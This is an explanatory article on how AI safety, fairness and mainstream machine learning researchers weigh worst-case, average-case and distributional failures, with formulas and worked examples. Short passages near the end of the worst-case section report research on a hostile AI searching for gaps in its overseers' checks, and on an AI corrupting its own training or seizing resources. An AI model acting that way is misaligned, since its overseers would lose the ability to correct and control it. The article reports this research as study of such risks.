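# Worst-case, average-case and distributional reasoning in AI safety, fairness research and machine learning

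## Three research communities and how each scores a failure

Worst-case, average-case and distributional reasoning are three ways of judging how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system works and how much harm it may do. Average-case reasoning looks at the system's expected performance over the inputs it typically receives. Worst-case reasoning looks at the most harmful result within a stated set of inputs, groups or situations, though fields differ over what belongs in that set. Distributional reasoning looks at how benefits and harms are spread across people. Engineers in mainstream machine learning mostly rely on averages. Researchers in AI safety, who try to keep AI systems from behaving dangerously, give most weight to the worst case. Fairness researchers, who belong to the wider field of AI ethics, look at whom the errors affect. These approaches overlap, and many people use more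 than one.

### The vocabulary they share

A machine learning *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which a computer adjusts by working through examples. Engineers call that adjustment training. It needs a *loss*, a number that measures how bad one output is. For a model that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A *data distribution* describes which inputs occur and how often: photographs from a specialist clinic follow one distribution, and photographs that people take at home on their phones follow another. A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of test cases with an agreed way of scoring, so that researchers can compare models. A *subgroup* is a part of the data that shares some feature, such as patients over seventy. (Distributional reasoning, despite the name, concerns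 the spread of harm over people and has no special tie to data distributions.)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the mole model reads 10,000 photographs and gets 300 wrong. Its average loss is 0.03, an error rate of 3%, which is the figure a benchmark table would show. The model gets 180 of the 9,000 photographs of light-skinned patients wrong (2%) and 120 of the 1,000 photographs of dark-skinned patients wrong (12%). The average hides this gap because it weights each subgroup by its size (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%). Suppose also that a tester discovers a pattern, invisible to a doctor, that makes the model classify almost any melanoma as harmless when added to the photograph. None of the 10,000 test photographs contained the pattern, so all three error rates stay the same.

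An engineer would normally report the 3%, a fairness researcher would report both the 12% and the 2%, and a safety researcher would report the pattern. All three would be describing the same model accurately.

### What each community studies and where it publishes

Mainstream machine learning tries to make models do more tasks, and do them better and more cheaply. It draws on engineering and statistics, and its focus on averages comes from statistics. The standard method, empirical risk minimization, picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training data, which is expected to also do well on average on new data from the same distribution. The main outlets are large conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, where a small share of papers deal with safety or ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) counts 2,825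 such papers out of 48,122 at those four conferences since 2020, or about 6%.

AI safety began with philosophical arguments that a machine much more capable than people might escape their control. As Roytburg and Miller recount, the 2016 agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this worry into technical questions: how to avoid harmful side effects, stop a system from collecting its reward in unintended ways, supervise work that is hard to check, let a system explore safely, and keep it reliable when the data change. Much of the field's toolkit comes from mathematics, control theory, cryptography and computer security. Cryptographers consider a cipher broken once a practical attack exists, however many messages it has protected, and safety researchers often think about models the same way.

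AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference entirely to itself. Companies and non-profit organisations do a growing share of the work, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, and many researchers publish on preprint servers or on two web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, partly because it is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere. Researchers who skip peer review also lose some of the objections that outsiders would raise. *What holds AI safety together?*, a co-authorship analysis of 200 hand-picked papers, likens the field to a "trading zone" in which universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge, money and computing power while each keeps its independence. Commenters pointed out that the sample is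 small.

Fairness researchers study whether AI systems serve some people worse than others and whether they deepen existing injustices. They use statistics to measure error rates by subgroup. They draw on law for ideas such as disparate impact, the principle that a rule can discriminate through its effects even if nobody intended it to. They draw on social science to study the institutions in which a system operates, including who collected the data, who can appeal a decision and who profits. Their main conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), both date from 2018 and also cover privacy, labour, the environment and other parts of AI ethics. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), a self-study of the first conference, describes its community as diverse and interdisciplinary, but still in need of stronger ties to real-world practice.

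### How far apart safety and ethics are

Two large studies have tried to measure how far apart AI safety and AI ethics are, one using co-authorship and the other mainly using the topics people write about.

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They classed papers with only safety keywords as pure safety and papers with only ethics keywords as pure ethics; 609 papers (9.5%) contained both. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set, linking coauthors. In that network, 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics.

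Just over half of the authors in the network (51%) had keywords from both lists in their papers. The separate percentages for collaborations inside safety (73.5%) and inside ethics (68.2%) give exactly 83.1% if the calculation leaves out every collaboration with one of these mixed authors. The figure would then describe only specialists and omit the people most likely to cross the divide. It also depends on the keyword lists. "Explainability" is on the safety list, although fairness researchers also write about it.

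Roytburg and Miller also report that contact between the fields depends on very few people. According to their abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between safety and ethics. Their results table counts authors instead of papers, and there the best-connected 5% account for 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random over the same network, the top 5% still accounted for 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the usual pattern of co-authorship, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else, and very little of it is specific to the divide between safety and ethics.

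Distances in the co-authorship network give a similarly modest result. Five or fewer co-author links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5% expected if labels were assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics are connected that closely, so by this measure ethics researchers are no farther from safety researchers than from one another.

The second study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), compared the content of 3,555 papers. The ethics set contained all 1,775 papers from AIES and FAccT. The safety set contained 1,780, combining an existing collection of peer-reviewed work with papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the two vocabularies, then drew up lists of risks and remedies by hand. One of the two researchers then labelled every title and abstract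 twice, once from the list for the paper's own field and once from the combined list. They counted an overlap when an ethics paper received a label from the safety list, or the reverse.

They found seven shared kinds of risk:

- models that nobody can interpret or explain
- badly specified requirements
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others cannot reproduce
- weak governance
- secrecy about training data
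- shifts in the data distribution
- malicious use

The remedies overlap too, especially in methods for learning human values and preferences. But the two fields often ask different questions about the same subject. When the data shift, for example, safety papers tend to focus on how far performance falls, and ethics papers on whether the system stays fair. Some concerns are mostly confined to one field. Terms found only in the ethics papers include racial disparity and recourse (a person's means of challenging an automated decision), while those found only in the safety papers include catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks (hidden triggers planted in a model).

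Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model score each paper for how seriously it engages with the other field and how far it combines the two. The scores put 95.4% of papers under "disengagement". They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the category also includes any paper that had no occasion to mention the other field, such as a technical note on detecting outliers. Of the other 163 papers, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without connecting them, 59 tried to bridge them, and 32 attacked the other field's framing of the problem.

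None of the 91 papers that bridge or attack deals with robustness against adversaries, the technical core of worst-case work, though about a fifth of the disengaged papers do. When the two fields argue with each other, they argue about values and governance.

Neither study compares mainstream machine learning with the other two communities, but the figures from Roytburg and Miller suggest that it is hard to separate from them. About 77% of the safety and ethics papers they studied appeared at general machine learning or language processing conferences, and the rest at specialist venues.

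### Whether there are two camps at all

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object to framing the debate as ethics against safety. They wrote after an open letter calling for a pause in AI development had set parts of the two communities against each other in public. They consider the opposition a caricature that becomes truer the more people repeat it. In their view, the supposed camps overlap, disagree internally and do not line up with political loyalties. The division also leaves out security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and people who want AI to advance faster. They argue that the labels mislead too, because reserving "safety" for human extinction implies that biased policing is not a safety issue for the people it harms.

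*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simplest definition of the field, on which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Research on biased hiring software would then qualify, though safety researchers often talk about their own field as though it were narrower.

Bristow and colleagues accept that the differences exist. They think safety researchers consider uncontrollable AI much more likely than ethics researchers do. They describe the values behind safety work as mainly utilitarian, aimed at the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the values behind ethics work as egalitarian or as giving priority to the worst-off. They also trace the two communities to different disciplines. But they reject the conclusion that these tendencies make two closed groups, and the large share of mixed authors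 in the co-authorship data supports them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves treat the two-way split as a practical assumption. It seems safest to think of the communities as clusters of habits. A fairness researcher who trains a model to do as well as possible for its worst-served group is using worst-case reasoning, wherever the paper is published.

### What nobody has yet tested

The bibliometric evidence can't establish that training in security teaches people to think about worst cases, or that training in statistics teaches them to think about averages. Co-authorship data show who works together, and somebody who already worries about rare disasters may choose AI safety for that reason. The problems also differ. An average suits a film recommender, which makes millions of small mistakes, better than it suits a disaster that could happen only once. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the influence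 of disciplinary background among their open questions.

A direct test would ask researchers from all three communities to rank the same failures, but no published survey appears to have done this. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objects that a well-known survey of AI authors by AI Impacts did not recruit from FAccT or AIES. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared safety researchers with academics and industry engineers but had no fairness group. Safety researchers' average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry engineers. Safety researchers were also somewhat less familiar with a list of standard machine learning concepts that included empirical risk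 minimization. These gaps are consistent with background shaping judgement, but only about a tenth of the 111 respondents worked in safety, most of those came through a single fellowship, and the questions were about beliefs, not about how to score a failure.

The closest thing to a test of how these communities differ is a survey of 93 researchers in technical, sociotechnical, governance and philosophical work on AI (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026, *Studying People to Study AI*). Respondents rated four scenarios: programmers losing their skills, smaller languages dying out, human extinction, and biased decisions in courts, medicine and hiring. The disciplines did not differ significantly in how much risk they saw, but technical researchers were less inclined than sociotechnical researchers to prefer evidence from studies of real people over benchmarks and other technical methods.

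That is only weak evidence against deep differences in how the communities weigh harm. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which attracts people who already want the fields to engage with each other, and their technical category mixes safety researchers with others. The questionnaire also defined risk as likelihood multiplied by severity, so respondents had no way to record that they would put extinction first because nothing could be worse, or biased decisions first because of who suffers from them.

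## What "worst case" means in robustness, fairness and catastrophic-risk research

Asking the three communities to rank the same failures would also be hard because they mean different things by "worst case". Theoretical computer scientists mean the hardest input an algorithm could receive. *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness* (Pira and Rebentrost, 2026) explains that a problem counts as hard if some of its instances are hard, even if most are easy. Fairness researchers usually mean the group of people with the highest error rate, and catastrophic-risk researchers mean an irreversible disaster. One formula covers both the hardest input and the group with the highest error rate, but it needs changes to cover an irreversible disaster.

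### The general formula

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the formula, apart from small differences in notation, as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

The expression is easiest to read from the inside out. An input, such as a photograph of a mole, is *x*, and the right answer for it is *y*. θ (theta) stands for the numbers that training adjusts, so each value of θ is one candidate model, and ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*) is that model's loss on that input. *Q* is a data distribution, and 𝔼 is the expected (average) loss under it. The *uncertainty set*, 𝒰, contains the distributions the model might encounter. The maximum is the model's highest expected loss under any distribution in 𝒰, and the minimum selects the model for which this loss is lowest.

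If 𝒰 contains a single distribution, the worst-case loss is the average loss on that distribution, which empirical risk minimization aims to make low. Average-case reasoning is the special case in which the designer claims to know what data the model will be used on.

Operations researchers use the same formula and call 𝒰 an ambiguity set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) credits the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Many later versions let 𝒰 contain every distribution within some distance of the observed data, and shrinking that distance to zero gives back the average-case problem. A larger set protects against more distributions, but Sagawa and colleagues warn that a very broad one can produce overly pessimistic models, tuned to implausible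 distributions.

### Permitted changes and groups of people

In research on adversarial robustness, 𝒰 contains everything that an attacker could turn the normal data into. Start from a normal distribution *D* and let the attacker alter each input by some change δ (delta) from a permitted set *S*, such as all changes too faint to see. Every way of choosing the changes produces another distribution, and 𝒰 holds them all. Because the attacker can choose separately for each input, the most damaging distribution is the one in which every input has received its own most damaging change. The maximum then moves inside the average:

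$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ \ell(\theta;x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

This is the central objective of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, in which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trace its form back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Despite the name, it is still partly an average. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note that the usual robustness score is an expectation over the data, "not a worst case guarantee". For example, Mądry and colleagues report that their network for classifying small photographs kept 46% accuracy under a strong attack, which means it still classified 46% of the photographs correctly. The figure doesn't measure how much harm the errors on the other 54% would do.

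In fairness research the maximum runs over groups of people. Suppose nobody knows in what proportions the listed groups will use a system, so that 𝒰 contains every possible mixture of them. The expected loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, and a weighted average can't exceed its largest member. The worst mixture therefore consists entirely of the worst-served group, and the formula reduces to

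$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

where *g* is a group and *P*<sub>*g*</sub> the distribution of its data. It has the same shape as maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is best, and group DRO is a training method built on it. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) presents it as an alternative to equal error rates: instead of making the groups' errors match, the designer makes the largest one as small as possible.

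Mathematically, the groups need not be people. Sagawa and colleagues use photographs of waterbirds on land as one group, which makes up 56 of 4,795 training images. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) covers the standing instructions that developers give to chatbots. Its 24 groups are ways of phrasing the same question, with no inference about who the user is. A good worst-group score on groups like these shows that a system copes with unusual inputs, but whether it also shows fairness depends on who sends those inputs.

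### One thousand users and three models

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 users each submit one input. Of these users, 900 are in group A and 100 are in group B. An attacker can alter the inputs within agreed limits.

| Model | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Average error | Worst-group error | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2% (18 people) | 20% (20 people) | 3.8% | 20% | 30% |
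| Y | 5% (45 people) | 6% (6 people) | 5.1% | 6% | 60% |
| Z | 8% (72 people) | 9% (9 people) | 8.1% | 9% | 15% |

An engineer who minimizes average error picks X, which makes 38 errors, compared with 51 for Y and 81 for Z. A fairness researcher who minimizes error for the worst-served group picks Y, and a security researcher picks Z. All three apply the same formula with different uncertainty sets. The engineer's set contains one distribution, with A and B in the ratio 90 to 10. The fairness researcher's set contains every mixture of A and B, and the security researcher's contains every version of the 1,000 inputs that the attacker can produce.

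An engineer can also take a position between these. If *b* is the share of users who belong to group B, X errs at a rate of 2% + 18% × *b* and Y at 5% + 1% × *b*. The two rates are equal when *b* is about 18%. An engineer who allows for group B growing to 15% of users should still choose X, whose error rate would be at most 4.7%, compared with 5.15% for Y. If group B might reach 30%, Y is the better choice, because X could err 7.4% of the time and Y only 5.3%. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) finds a similar range in measures of welfare, where weakening an imagined adversary produces objectives that focus less on the worst-off.

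The attack column is an average over users, so Z's 15% could mean that attacks succeed against 10% of group A and 60% of group B (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%). In that case, the security researcher's choice would leave group B badly exposed without this being visible in the table.

### A failure that harms everyone at once

Now suppose that only model X depends on a shared server that fails once in 10,000 rounds of use, where a round is one input from each user. When the server fails, it harms all 1,000 users at once. A one-round test has a 99.99% chance of missing the failure, so X keeps its average error of 3.8% and its worst-group error of 20%. The attack score also stays at 30%, because the attacker can alter only the inputs, not the server.

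Even an engineer who knows about the server failure gains little by adding it to the scores. If the failure counts as one more error for each user, X's average error rises from 3.8% to about 3.81% and its worst-group error from 20% to about 20.01%. X still has the best average of the three models.

The scores barely move because expected loss adds up what happens to each user separately. A fault that struck each user independently, also with a probability of 1 in 10,000, would harm the same average of 0.1 users per round as the server failure and have the same effect on every error rate in the table. But the chance of it hitting all 1,000 users in the same round is 1 in 10<sup>4,000</sup>, compared with 1 in 10<sup>4</sup> for the server failure. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by their consequences, separates expected loss from loss under stress for this kind of reason.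 Its stress scenarios cover the failure of a shared component and losses that strike many users together.

### Thresholds, heavy tails and harm that nobody can undo

Catastrophic-risk researchers change what the loss measures. Let *L* be the total harm that a system does to everybody over some period. One approach sets a threshold *t* and demands that the probability of exceeding it stay below a limit *p*:

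$$P(L>t)\le p$$

Commercial aviation works roughly this way, with a design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines such limits as pairs of likelihood and severity. Several pairs form a curve on a graph of deaths against frequency, with deadlier accidents required to be rarer.

If 𝒰 includes a distribution that makes the catastrophe certain, a system that would fail once in a hundred years scores as badly as one that would fail once in a million. Distinguishing them requires some limit on probability, which the general formula can include. Kuhn and colleagues describe a theorem by which each of a broad class of risk measures, including conditional value at risk (CVaR), equals the worst expected loss over a particular set of distributions. The mathematical gap is therefore narrower than it first looks, and the main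 change is that *L* describes a whole possible future, while ℓ describes one input.

Another approach looks at the tail of the loss distribution, which contains the rare, very large losses. A tail is heavy if those losses are too likely to ignore. Suppose the chance of exceeding a given level of harm falls only tenfold each time that level rises tenfold. Events that harm between 10 and 100 people then add as much to expected harm as events that harm between 100 and 1,000, or between a million and ten million, and the total keeps growing with the size of the largest possible event. A record of ordinary days won't show how large that event could be. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which covers insurance for AI agents, warns that losses could become heavy-tailed if little effort goes into controlling them. With a heavy enough tail, selling more policies would increase exposure to catastrophe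 faster than it increased premiums.

Whether a failure can be reversed matters separately from how large it is. In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano argues that average performance is enough as long as no small number of decisions matters much, because developers can then retrain a model on its mistakes before they add up. If ρ is the most harm one decision could do and *k* is the number of decisions made before retraining catches up, the aim is to fall short of a well-aligned system over *T* decisions by no more than a constant times ρ*k*√*T*. Since √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average shortfall per decision shrinks over time. The proof covers only a simpler class of models than neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. But if a single decision could let an AI system corrupt its own training or permanently seize resources, ρ is as large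 as everything at stake and the bound is useless. Christiano adds that low stakes don't make a world safe, because it could still deteriorate through thousands of small steps that people fail to understand.

Few people can put numbers on *t* and *p* for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) takes as its model a 1975 study of nuclear reactors that broke accidents down into smaller failures and combined their probabilities, but it finds that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger precautions, as a stand-in for likelihood and severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer 0% on stating its risk tolerance in numbers, although the developer's framework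 does define severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) wants alignment researchers to bound both the probability and the size of the worst outcomes. Navaie treats the aviation target only as an analogy, because AI lacks the accident statistics and well-defined failure modes that support it. *R-BED* recommends a tail figure only where evaluators can defend a probability distribution for the losses. Where they can't, it recommends describing a severe but plausible scenario and asking whether the system and the organisation could withstand it, without attaching a probability.

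### Who draws up the set

Researchers and lawmakers have to choose how much harm counts as catastrophic. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI models, gives a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm. A server failure that killed all 1,000 of its users would be far above the Californian threshold but thousands of times smaller than the paper's example.

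Fairness researchers have to decide which groups to list. In the table, Y looks best for the worst-served group, with 6 errors among the 100 people in group B. If all six fell on the ten members of group B who are over seventy, their error rate would be 60%. A researcher who listed them separately would prefer Z if Z's errors were spread evenly. Kearns and colleagues, in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), studied how a model can look fair on every listed group but be unfair to subgroups that nobody listed.

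*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) shows that worst-group accuracy tends to fall as the number of groups rises, even if the model is equally good for all of them, because the lowest of many noisy scores is likely to be low by chance. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) tested whether rewording a language model's instructions improved its worst-group score. On one benchmark, dividing the same test examples into ten random groups cut the number of statistically significant gains from 17 to zero, although the size of the effect stayed the same.

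Researchers have also talked past each other because they disagreed about which attacks to consider, most clearly in work on image recognition. Mądry and colleagues offered a guarantee that no permitted attack would fool a network with a low enough adversarial loss. Many papers on defending against such attacks used the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that this attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. They counted well over fifty papers that assumed tiny changes, but could find no real product or service whose attackers would have to make their changes undetectable.

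The guarantee and the objection are both correct, because a defence can hold against every change in *S* and still do nothing about the person who knocks over the sign. There was no agreed *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

Language models have made it harder to agree on what counts as the worst case. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that researchers on image attacks could compare defences under a shared limit, such as changing each pixel by no more than 8 steps out of 255. There is no comparable limit for an attacker who may type anything into a chatbot, and some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model. Two teams can therefore both report worst-case results after testing against quite different attackers.

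Buck Shlegeris writes in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that AI safety researchers also confuse one another. If a hostile AI system is searching for a gap in its overseers' checks, one may be enough, however rare gaps are. If the worry is that ordinary training might happen to produce a hostile system, the risk depends on how common such systems are among those training could produce, because training doesn't search for them. Shlegeris wrote the essay after noticing that he had been mixing up the two arguments himself.

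## The case for judging a system by its average performance

Most machine learning systems make many decisions that each matter a little. A spam filter that sorts a million messages a day with an error rate of 0.2% makes 2,000 mistakes, and one with an error rate of 0.3% makes 3,000. An engineer who picks the first filter spares people 1,000 mistakes a day without having to know who would have suffered them. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, model X served group B badly, but choosing Y or Z would have meant 13 or 43 more errors in total. Defenders of averages also think it is fair to count every case equally, a view the economist John Harsanyi defended on philosophical grounds.

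Average error is also usually much easier to estimate and minimize than worst-case error. Engineers can estimate it accurately from a modest number of examples, and a computer can search for the model that minimizes it.

### Training and testing on averages

Empirical risk minimization picks the model

$$\hat{\theta}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

where *n* is the number of training examples. The formula adds up the model's loss on each example, divides by *n*, and selects the θ for which the result is lowest. "Risk" is the statistician's word for expected loss. What the engineer really wants is low expected loss on future inputs, which nobody can compute in advance, so the average over past examples stands in for it.

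A model's average loss on its training examples tends to understate its loss on new cases. Modern neural networks usually have far more parameters than training examples, and Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, points out that such a network could memorize its examples and learn nothing about new ones. Engineers therefore hold some examples back and test the finished model on those. If the held-out cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as future inputs, and nobody used them to choose the model, the expected value of their average loss equals the model's expected loss in use. The average tends to get closer to that expected loss as the number of held-out cases grows.

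For an error rate *p* measured on *m* cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*). The mole model's 3% error rate on 10,000 photographs has a margin of about 0.3 percentage points. If only 50 of the photographs had shown dark-skinned patients, and the model had got 6 of those wrong, the estimated error rate for that group would be 12%, with a margin of 9 points. The true rate could then plausibly be from 3% to 21%. Even at equal error rates, the margin for 50 cases is about 14 times as wide as for 10,000.

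Estimates of the tail are also noisy, because the worst 0.5% of 10,000 cases is only 50 cases. If a type of failure never occurs in 10,000 tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. An engineer who ranks models by their performance on the worst group or the worst cases may be ranking them partly by chance.

Machine learning researchers have not always made good use of this advantage. *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (2018), a review of papers on learning from labelled examples at the 2017 NeurIPS conference, found that 32% gave confidence intervals for performance and that none of those explained how they had calculated them.

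### Algorithms with terrible worst cases

Computer scientists have long known of algorithms that work well in practice but perform very badly in the worst case. Quicksort sorts a list by picking one item, the pivot, dividing the others into smaller and larger items, and repeating this on each part. Sorting a million items in random order takes about 25 million comparisons. But if the program always uses the first item as the pivot and the list is already sorted, each division removes only one item, and the program needs about 500 billion comparisons.

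Programmers use quicksort anyway, because it is fast on ordinary lists and needs little extra memory. Already sorted lists are common, though, so an average over random orderings would be a poor guide to how this version performs. Programmers usually fix this by choosing the pivot at random. A slow run is then very unlikely for any list, because the average is now over the program's random choices and no longer depends on the data.

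The simplex method, a more famous case, solves linear programs, which are problems such as finding the cheapest shipping plan that stays within every warehouse's capacity. The constraints define a region of possible plans, and the method moves between corners of that region, improving the plan until it can improve no further. Roughgarden notes that it routinely handles millions of variables and constraints. Yet in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed linear programs on which its running time grows exponentially. The ellipsoid method, which Khachiyan applied to linear programming in 1979, has a polynomial guarantee (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). Worst-case analysis therefore favors the ellipsoid method, even though it is much slower in practice.

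*Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar gap in comparing networks. A computer can quickly tell whether almost any two networks have the same structure, but no known method is guaranteed to work in polynomial time for every pair.

Roughgarden objects that worst-case analysis implicitly assumes data that obey Murphy's Law, as if an opponent had picked the input after studying the algorithm. He calls this "rather paranoid" outside security applications. He sees the appeal of a worst-case guarantee for general-purpose tools, such as a programming language's built-in sorting routine, because users then don't have to know which inputs matter. But fairly simple methods often train neural networks well, even though researchers once wrote that problem off as intractable, and an engineer who insisted on a worst-case guarantee would never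 have tried to solve it.

### Smoothed analysis

Average-case analysis seemed the obvious way to explain the simplex method's success, and in the 1970s and 1980s several mathematicians proved that it is fast on random linear programs. Unfortunately, real linear programs don't look random. Spielman and Teng (2008), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, proposed a compromise in which an adversary picks the problem and chance then alters every number in it slightly. If *T*(*x*) is the running time on a problem *x* of a given size, the three measures are

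$$\text{worst case: }\max_x T(x)\qquad \text{average case: }\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[T(x)]\qquad \text{smoothed: }\max_x \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[T(x+\sigma\lVert x\rVert g)\big]$$

Here μ is a chosen distribution of problems, *g* is random noise from a bell curve, ‖*x*‖ measures how large the problem's numbers are, and σ sets the strength of the noise relative to them. The smoothed measure becomes the worst case as σ shrinks to zero, and an average case when σ is so large that the noise swamps the original problem. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has a smoothed running time polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/σ. The very slow problems are therefore isolated. An adversary can find one, but adding a little random noise makes it manageable on average.

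Mathematicians have since tightened the result, but Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, doubt that it explains why the method works in practice. In most real linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of the entries are non-zero, while the noise makes all of them non-zero. If the noise changes only the non-zero entries, Klee and Minty's examples still take exponential time under at least one rule for choosing the next corner. The theory's performance guarantee also improves with more noise, whereas software manuals advise users to enter their numbers as precisely as possible. Real problems can also be very sensitive to small changes in the data. In one well-known test problem, randomly changing a constraint's coefficients by as little as 0.1% made the original solution violate that constraint by 150% on average.

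Bach and colleagues instead consulted textbooks, source code, user manuals and developers to learn how people program the method and prepare its inputs. They proved that its expected running time is polynomial under assumptions based on what they found, such as the small errors that real software tolerates. This supports the engineers' general view that a good prediction depends on knowing the conditions of use.

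The comparison with AI systems is limited because quicksort and the simplex method are merely slow in their worst cases, and an operator can stop a slow program. An AI system's worst output may do damage before anyone notices. The history of algorithms is good evidence that worst cases can be unrepresentative, but it provides little evidence about how much harm they do when they occur.

### Benchmarks as a way of organizing research

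Averages also helped machine learning researchers organize their field. Navaie criticizes average-case habits in safety research but credits shared benchmarks, such as ImageNet (labelled photographs) and GLUE (language tasks), with making results publicly comparable. Roughgarden observes a similar effect in algorithm design, where most computer scientists, once they agree on a measure of performance, look for ways to beat the current best.

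Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, documented how common this habit had become by the end of the 2010s. They took the 100 most cited papers from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences of 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences by hand for the qualities the papers presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization to other data or tasks in 89%, and efficiency in 84%. Only 15% explained how the project met a need in society, 98% didn't mention possible negative effects, and none mentioned justice.

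Birhane and colleagues found that the papers they reviewed consistently measured performance as average correctness over individual predictions, weighted equally, and never discussed that choice. They object that equal weighting can neglect people who are rare in the data. A defender of averages could reply that any other weighting also needs a justification.

The study records what researchers wrote to persuade reviewers, which may differ from what they believed. It also covers influential papers only. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, looked more widely, using word lists to classify 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Computer vision papers emphasized performance, generalizability and novelty, but papers on computer architecture and operating systems also stressed performance, so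 the habit is not peculiar to AI. (Birhane and colleagues had warned that keyword methods miss values expressed more subtly.)

*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) describes a feedback loop in which valuing performance measures leads later researchers to pursue the same goal. Engineers would worry less about this loop if the benchmark average captured everything they cared about.

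### Right on average, but unreliable

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks by using tools such as browsers and databases. Two agents can both succeed 90% of the time even if one always fails on the same tenth of its tasks and the other has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any task. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but they can never fully trust the second, which has only a 66% chance of doing the same task correctly four times in a row.

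*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested this kind of reliability on questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When models had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the same five averaged 86%, and the weakest model shown in the main comparison scored 18.6%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped far less with visual perception than with text.

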